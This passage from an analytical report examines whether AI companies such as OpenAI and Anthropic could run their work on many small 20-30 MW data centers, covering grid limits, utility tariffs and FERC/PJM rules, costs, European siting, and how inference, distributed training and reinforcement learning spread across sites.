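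Adding a system that used waste heat from the data centers to warm those buildings brought the total reduction to 4.4 MW, more than enough to get below the limit. That result assumed that the buildings used ordinary electric heaters. If they had efficient heat pumps, the reduction was only 1.6 MW, because heat pumps use less electricity, but that was still enough. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that the cost and construction time of the heat network are open questions. Laying hot-water pipes under San Francisco's streets could easily take longer than replacing a transformer.

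A 25 MW site would overload that transformer even if it were the only customer. It would probably have to connect to a larger substation or a higher-voltage line, which is one reason an old steelworks is more useful than an empty suburban warehouse.

Capacity can also run out at particular times of day. Lorica (2026), in *There's a catch with smaller AI data centers*, describes a model of a 25 MW site near Houston that had spare capacity at night but almost none on summer afternoons. The operator could use batteries to get through those hours. For a six-hour afternoon, it would need:

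25 MW × 6 hours = 150 MWh

That is more than twice the storage at the Nevada site. The operator could instead pause the chips or send their work elsewhere. The planners of the substation pilot expect to move work only about 0.1% of the time, or roughly nine hours a year. A site with Houston's pattern would have to move work far more often, so the pilot depends on choosing substations carefully.

A new data center can lower other customers' electricity rates if the grid has spare capacity. Lorica cites a study in which adding a 500 MW customer lowered everyone else's rates by about 6% when the infrastructure already existed, but raised them by about 3% when it didn't. This may help explain why utilities welcome requests that they can serve with existing equipment. It also gives developers a good argument to make to worried residents.

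### Rules for large customers

A 25 MW customer is small for the AI industry but large for most utilities. Many utilities have special tariffs (prices and conditions) for their largest customers. The presentation *Emerging Trends in Data Center Tariffs and Rate Design Across the U.S* (2026) describes a database of 65 large-customer tariffs and service rules in 33 states. According to Lorica, half of the 55 plans in a separate analysis set their size threshold at 25 MW or less.

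A 2026 review by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle found tariff thresholds ranging from under 1 MW to 150 MW, Utility Dive reported. Some tariffs add up a customer's demand across several sites, so a company with four 25 MW sites in one utility's territory could count as a 100 MW customer.

Five of the eight tariffs in the review required a minimum contract length or a minimum payment. One Louisiana tariff has a minimum term of five years, which would be awkward for an AI company that wanted a site only until its large campus opened. The company could rent from a landlord who takes on the utility contract, but the landlord would probably want a long lease. Small sites under these tariffs make more sense as permanent capacity than as temporary capacity.

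Federal rules may be less strict for small sites. The US Energy Secretary had proposed treating any customer above 20 MW as a large load, which would have covered most of the sites that OpenAI and Anthropic are looking for. In a June 18 order, FERC (2026) suggested 50 MW at a single site as a reasonable threshold.

PJM, which runs the grid in much of the eastern United States, has a new rule against splitting a large project into several 25 MW pieces. On October 9, FERC rejected most of PJM's plan for connecting large customers, partly because the plan intruded on the states' powers, according to Howland (2026), in *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*. But FERC approved the rule, which combines related facilities within one mile of each other once their total demand reaches 50 MW, Lorica writes.

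| Related sites in PJM's area | Total | Combined? |
|---|---|---|
| Two 25 MW sites half a mile apart | 50 MW | Yes |
| Two 20 MW sites half a mile apart | 40 MW | No |
| Two 25 MW sites five miles apart | 50 MW | No |

The rule is unlikely to affect a company that spreads its sites across the country. It matters more to one that wants several buildings in an established data center cluster such as Loudoun County, Virginia, where suitable sites are often close together.

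PJM has since proposed to study large customers and new power plants together in a one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). If FERC approves this and the 50 MW threshold applies, two neighboring 25 MW sites could wait a year for a study that either alone would avoid.

None of these rules removes the need for local permission. Lorica notes that small sites may still require backup generators, air permits and noise controls. A developer with forty sites might need approval from as many as forty local governments. If one refused, the developer would lose only 25 MW, whereas it could lose a gigawatt if a large campus were refused.

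### Cost per megawatt

Small sites lose some economies of scale because each one needs its own security, maintenance staff, network links and spare parts. But Erwan Menard, Crusoe's product chief, told The Deep View that modular data centers "compare well with a gigawatt data center" on the cost of each token, the unit of text that AI models process. Crusoe sells both kinds, which makes his claim a little more credible, but he gave no figures.

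Even a fairly large difference in construction costs might not matter much, because computers make up $30 billion of Epoch AI's estimate of $44 billion per gigawatt of IT power. If everything else costs 30% more at a small site, the total rises by less than 10%:

$30 billion + ($14 billion × 1.3) = $48.2 billion per gigawatt

For a site with 17 MW of IT power, the extra cost would be about $70 million. At the rate Anthropic agreed to pay Nscale in West Virginia, the site would bring in about $270 million a year in rent before running costs. The extra cost would equal about three months' rent, so it could be worth paying to open a year earlier.

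Smaller projects are also easier to finance. The whole site would cost about $800 million, including chips, whereas Nscale may need up to $20 billion for its first building in West Virginia. Investors at the Bisnow conference said far more lenders can take part in deals below 100 MW. The investors also regard buildings near cities as safer, because the owner could find another use for them if demand for AI fell. Nscale's difficulty financing its campus suggests that easier financing is a real advantage.

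### Britain and the Nordic countries

Most of the talks CNBC described were in Europe, where the American tariffs and PJM's rule don't apply. The Nordic countries offer cheap electricity, much of it from hydropower, and a cold climate. Cooling the chips takes less power there than in Texas, which leaves more for computing. Suppose a Nordic site draws 1.15 MW for every megawatt of IT power, compared with about 1.45 MW at Abilene:

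25 ÷ 1.15 = about 21.7 MW of IT power

21.7 ÷ 103 × 50,000 = about 10,500 chips

That is about a quarter more chips than the same power supply could support at Abilene. The drawbacks are the distance from most users and Europe's general shortage of land and power, which can delay a grid connection even where electricity is cheap.

Britain is closer to many users and business customers, but its electricity is expensive. OpenAI paused its British project partly for that reason, which may also be why CNBC's sources placed its European search only in the Nordics.

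Expensive power is less of an obstacle than it sounds. If British electricity cost $100 more per MWh than Nordic electricity, a 25 MW site running all year would pay an extra:

25 MW × 8,760 hours × $100 = about $22 million

That is about 8% of the $270 million a year that the site's computing might be worth. A company that urgently needed capacity could accept this, especially if a British data center had room immediately. On a gigawatt campus, the same price difference would cost almost $900 million a year, so it makes more sense to build the biggest campuses where electricity is cheap.

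### Deals signed since September

As of early December 2026, neither company seems to have announced a lease for a 20-30 MW site. Anthropic had signed its first data center lease in Australia, according to a September 16 Wallstreetcn headline. But the talks CNBC reported were about Europe and the United States, so the Australian lease doesn't show that they succeeded, even if the site is 20-30 MW.

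The lack of announcements is only weak evidence that the talks failed. At Nscale's rate, renting a 25 MW site for five years would cost $1.4 billion to $2 billion, depending on whether the 25 MW is facility power or IT power. That is at most about 0.2% of the $895.4 billion in commitments Anthropic reported in November, so Anthropic could sign several such leases without describing each one. Landlords also often keep their tenants' names confidential, as the developer of the Tydal data center in Norway did. The first public sign of a small deal may well be a local planning document or a landlord's accounts.

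## Which AI work can run on many small sites

A site with 25 MW of facility power can power about 8,300 of the chips Oracle installed at Abilene. That is far more than an AI company needs to run one copy of a large model, so small sites suit inference well. Training a leading model across several such sites is possible but harder.

### How a site answers a request

When a programmer asks a coding agent to fix a bug, the request goes to a router, software that assigns it to a group of chips at one of the sites. Those chips already hold a complete copy of the model's weights, the numbers learned in training.

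The largest models need a group of chips because they don't fit on one, as AMD's *Accelerating Mixture-of-Experts Execution with FarSkip-Collective Models* explains. A hypothetical model with a trillion weights of one byte each takes up 1,000 gigabytes (GB). The chips at Abilene have a little under 200 GB of memory each, so the model needs at least six of them. In practice it needs more, because the requests take up memory too.

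The chips then process the prompt, which here includes the programmer's question and the relevant code. They work on its tokens more or less at once and save the intermediate results, known as cached context. After that, they generate the answer one token at a time. Each new token takes another pass through the model, but the chips use the cached context to avoid reprocessing earlier tokens.

The chips in a group exchange results many times per token and sit idle while they wait for one another, so they need very fast links. Argonne National Laboratory's slides *Pretraining LLMs* (2026) call one common way of splitting a model "chatty" and advise keeping it inside a single machine.

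Different groups have nothing to exchange, so they don't have to be in the same building. Google Cloud's *Inference model serving with Cross-Cloud Network solution overview* describes adding capacity by running more copies of the model in parallel. If each copy took up a full Nvidia rack of 72 chips, a 25 MW site could run:

8,300 ÷ 72 = about 115 copies

### What an operator loses by spreading requests out

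Each site has to store its own copy of every model it offers. Storage for 1,000 GB costs almost nothing compared with an $800 million site. But keeping a rarely used model loaded at forty sites would waste chips, so an operator would probably run it at only a few.

Cached context is a bigger problem, because if the router sends the programmer's next message to a different site, the chips there have to reprocess the whole conversation. Google Cloud found that this reprocessing was the main bottleneck for requests with a lot of context, such as those from coding agents. Queues delayed short chat requests more than reprocessing did.

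The operator could send the cached context to the new site instead. For the version of Meta's Llama 3 model with 70 billion weights, it takes up about 0.33 megabytes per token. Over a link that carries 25 gigabits per second (Gbps), with eight bits to a byte, a conversation of 100,000 tokens would take:

100,000 × 0.33 MB = 33 GB

33 × 8 ÷ 25 = about 11 seconds

Newer models often have smaller caches, but keeping each conversation at one site is usually simpler. *llm-d 1.0, an open source stack for distributed inference* (Lohmeyer and Horgan, 2026) describes software whose router takes account of where the cached context is.

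A busy site can use spare chips at a quiet one only if the same router covers both. Google Cloud's *About multi-cluster Inference Gateway* describes a system that pools chips across regions and reroutes requests when a site fails. In one Google Cloud example, two regions each run Google's Gemma 3 model on four chips, and requests go to the region nearer the user unless it is down.

With pooling, many small sites need less spare capacity than a few large ones. If an operator has n equal sites and wants to survive the loss of any one, each site can run at no more than (n − 1) ÷ n of its capacity:

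| Number of sites | Highest safe load |
|---|---|
| 2 | 50% |
| 10 | 90% |
| 40 | 97.5% |

An operator would also keep some chips free for peaks in demand. Still, forty sites in different places are unlikely to fail together the way the two running buildings at Abilene reportedly did in January 2026.

### How much distance matters for inference

Lorica reports that Google has demonstrated routing requests across clusters in the United States and Europe with less than 1% routing overhead. That figure doesn't include the cost of the network, spare chips or staff at each site, and Lorica cautions that networking and operations also cost money.

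Distance also adds a delay that no router can remove. A signal takes about 5 microseconds to travel a kilometer through optical fiber, according to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*. Over 7,000 km of fiber, roughly the distance between the eastern United States and Europe, a round trip takes:

7,000 km × 5 microseconds × 2 = 70 milliseconds

A user in London would wait about 20 milliseconds longer for an answer from a site 2,000 km away in the Nordics. That is less than 1% of the wait if the answer takes ten seconds to generate. Real routes are longer and pass through more equipment, but the delay would usually still be too short to notice.

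This weakens the argument, made by both Bisnow and JLL's *2026 Global Data Center Market Outlook*, that inference has to be close to its users. The argument holds for live voice conversations, where people notice short pauses, but it is weak for chatbots and coding agents, whose users already wait seconds or minutes for an answer. OpenAI and Anthropic could therefore serve many European customers from the Nordics. Privacy rules may be a stronger reason to choose a British site. JLL expects these rules to increase demand in Europe for "sovereign" computing, which generally means keeping data under a particular country's control.

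### Why training needs a faster network

Epoch AI calculates that 3.7 million Nvidia chips could do 100 times as much computing as xAI's Grok 4 took to train, in about 100 days. Those chips could therefore train a model like Grok 4 in about a day. On a single 25 MW site, it would take:

3.7 million ÷ 8,300 = about 450 days

A company that wanted such a model within a few months would have to link several small sites, but it could train a much smaller model on one.

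The simplest way to link sites is to give each one a full copy of the model. Each site processes a different part of a batch of training text and calculates how every weight should change. The sites exchange and average these changes, then all apply the same update before starting the next batch.

Take a model with 32 billion weights and two bytes for each weight's change. Between two sites with a 25 Gbps link, each exchange takes:

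32 billion × 2 bytes = 64 GB

64 × 8 ÷ 25 = about 20 seconds

If processing a batch takes 5 seconds, the chips spend four-fifths of their time waiting. They wait much less if the sites exchange changes less often:

| Updates between exchanges | Computing | Exchanging | Share of time spent waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 seconds | 20 seconds | 80% |
| 10 | 50 seconds | 20 seconds | 29% |
| 100 | 500 seconds | 20 seconds | 4% |
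| 500 | 2,500 seconds | 20 seconds | 1% |

In a training method called DiLoCo, each site updates its own copy of the model many times and then sends only the total change since the last exchange. The copies drift apart between exchanges, and averaging copies that have drifted too far gives a worse model. The operator has to choose an interval that keeps the chips busy without hurting the model much.

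Google DeepMind has since developed a version in which sites don't have to wait for one another. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports a simulation of eight data centers in which the new method needed 0.84 Gbps of bandwidth, compared with 198 Gbps for conventional training. Google also used the method to train a model with 12 billion weights across four US regions over links of 2-5 Gbps, more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronization. In tests on Gemma 4 models, average accuracy was 64.1%, compared with 64.4% for conventional training.

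### Training across distant sites

The AI company Core Automation trained a model with roughly 32 billion weights on clusters in the United States and Asia, up to 9,000 miles (about 14,500 km) apart. The clusters exchanged updates over a 25 Gbps connection, less often than in conventional training. Lorica reports that the results were slightly better than the company's baseline. The distance added little delay, because a signal crosses 14,500 km of fiber in less than a tenth of a second, while sending 64 GB over that connection takes about 20 seconds.

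An academic experiment had a worse result. Palanciyan, van Osch and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC*, trained a model with 0.6 billion weights on three supercomputers up to 7,400 km apart: Snellius in the Netherlands, LUMI in Finland and Frontier in Tennessee. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model is better at predicting text it hasn't seen.

| Training run | Perplexity |
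|---|---|
| One site | 28.2 |
| One site, with a higher learning rate | 24.5 |
| LUMI and Snellius | 37.5 |
| LUMI, Snellius and Frontier | 34.7 |

The two-site run also took almost 20 hours, while the one-site run took less than six. Adding a site across the Atlantic didn't lower quality further, so distance probably wasn't the main reason for the drop. But LUMI and Frontier dropped out partway through the three-site run and Snellius finished it alone, so comparing the two-site and three-site runs doesn't isolate the effect of distance.

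Palanciyan and colleagues also tested how often to exchange updates, using two groups of chips at LUMI. Each exchange, including saving the model, took about 110 seconds. Exchanges took up 32% of the running time when they happened every 100 updates, and 3.1% when they happened every 2,000. Each message was about 1.4 GB, which a 25 Gbps link could carry in half a second, so slow connections and software caused most of the delay. A company with its own links and better software could make exchanges much faster.

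Mixed hardware was a problem too. When both sites had the same amount of work, the faster one finished early and sat idle for 75% of the round. Giving the faster site more work cut its idle time to 8%. A company that rents small sites from several landlords may end up with a similar mix of chips. Sites that come and go seem easier to handle. Over nearly 24 hours, sites left the three-site run four times, and the system reassigned their unfinished data without losing or repeating any.

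Meta, by contrast, has built a network fast enough for frequent exchanges. Meta's *Building Prometheus* (2026) describes a planned 1 GW cluster that will link tens of thousands of chips in several buildings. The network spans more than 100 km, according to Lorica. A summary of the post gives a bandwidth of 16-48 petabits per second between each pair of regions. A petabit is a million gigabits, so even the low figure is 640,000 times the bandwidth of Core Automation's link. At 16 petabits per second, sending 64 GB would take about 0.03 milliseconds, plus half a millisecond for the signal to travel 100 km.

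The three projects can't be ranked. Meta's post describes a network and doesn't compare model quality. The other two projects used different baselines, and Core Automation's model was more than 50 times the size of the academic one.

The choice of baseline can change the result. Palanciyan and colleagues gave both methods the same amount of text, number of updates and total batch size. They argue that an earlier distributed system, Photon, beat its baseline because its sites made about eight times as many updates. In their own experiment, a higher learning rate improved the one-site model by 3.7 points, more than half of the 6.5-point gap between the one-site and three-site runs. Core Automation's small advantage could come from a similar difference, so I don't take it as evidence that distance improves training. Still, Core Automation's and Google's results together suggest that companies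 can train models of 12 to 32 billion weights across distant sites with little or no loss of quality.

### Would anyone train on forty small sites?

Leading models can be much larger than 32 billion weights, and the exchange takes longer as the model grows. With a trillion weights, it would take more than ten minutes at 25 Gbps:

1 trillion × 2 bytes × 8 ÷ 25 Gbps = 640 seconds

If each update took 5 seconds, exchanging changes every 100 updates would no longer keep the chips busy. The company would have to exchange changes less often, continue computing during exchanges, as Google's system does, or pay for faster links.

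Faster links are surprisingly cheap. Epoch AI designed a hypothetical 10 GW cluster of 23 sites along 4,800 km of fiber, with 6 petabits per second between neighbors. It estimated that the network would cost $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers. About $290 million of that was for the fiber. Spread over forty sites of 25 MW, the same fiber would cost:

$290 million ÷ 40 = about $7 million per site

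That is also less than 1% of the cost of a site. The company would still need permits to lay fiber through several states, and getting them could take more time than using small sites would save.

Epoch AI thinks training across sites is easier than most people assume, but it expects companies to prefer large campuses as long as they can get enough power for them. More sites mean more complicated software and more links that can fail. The smallest site in Epoch AI's design has 300 MW, twelve times the power of the sites in CNBC's report.

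Companies already spread some training across sites. Lockwood reports in *Multicluster training* that Google trained its Gemini model at several. Shilov (2026) reports in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* that these limits are pushing the largest clusters beyond single data centers. A 25 MW site holds less than a tenth of the 100,000 chips in such a cluster, so these companies are probably linking large sites.

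*From Pilots to Production* (2026) describes how three US nuclear weapons laboratories linked their supercomputers to continue training Llama models with up to 70 billion weights while keeping each laboratory's training data on site. They later used the system on classified machines. A hospital group or a government might also accept slower training to keep its data in place, but OpenAI and Anthropic mainly want capacity.

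### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is part of training, but much of it can run on small sites. The model generates many answers to math or coding problems, and software grades them. The training chips then adjust the weights to make the better answers more likely. Generating the answers is inference, so different sites can work on different problems.

Answers are also small enough to send easily. Suppose the sites produce 10,000 answers of 10,000 tokens each, at four bytes per token:

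10,000 × 10,000 × 4 bytes = 0.4 GB

Even one 25 Gbps link could carry all of them in about 0.13 seconds. Each site also needs the new weights after an update, and sending them would take 20 seconds for the 32-billion-weight model. In the meantime, the site can keep generating answers with the old weights. Training on these slightly outdated answers is usually acceptable if the delay is short, but it can become less effective if the delay grows.

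A company could therefore adjust the weights at a campus like Abilene and generate the answers at small sites. Epoch AI expects much of the computing in a very large training run to go to generating answers and artificial training text rather than to the initial training on ordinary text.

### How much of the work is inference?

JLL estimates that inference made up 9% of the world's data center workloads in 2025 and will make up 37% in 2030, according to Santos. Training's share falls slightly, from 14% to 13%. The rest is ordinary computing, such as websites and company databases. JLL also expects the world's data center capacity to grow by 97 GW, to 200 GW. If the shares are shares of capacity, they work out as follows:

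| | 2025 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| All data centers | 103 GW | 200 GW |
| Inference | 9 GW | 74 GW |
| Training | 14 GW | 26 GW |

So capacity for training nearly doubles even though its share falls, while capacity for inference grows about eightfold.

McKinsey's *The future of AI workloads* projects a similar share for inference in 2030, roughly 30-40% of data center demand. But it puts inference at more than half of AI computing, while JLL's figures imply nearly three-quarters. McKinsey expects inference to overtake training by 2030, a looser estimate than JLL's 2027.

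Recent sales fit the direction of both forecasts. Bisnow reports that inference accounted for 60% of new bookings in the latest quarter at Equinix, which rents out data center space. That figure probably overstates inference's share of the whole market, because many of Equinix's buildings are in or near large cities and developers of giant training campuses would mostly go elsewhere.

JLL says its forecast depends on people quickly adopting uses of AI that don't yet exist at scale. This dependence looks less risky for Anthropic than for the industry as a whole, because Anthropic's customers already want more than it can supply.

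The forecasts are also only a rough guide to how much work can be spread out, because the split between training and inference depends on where reinforcement learning is counted. If JLL counts it as training and half of the training capacity in 2030 goes to generating answers, only about 13 GW would need closely linked chips, slightly less than all training used in 2025.
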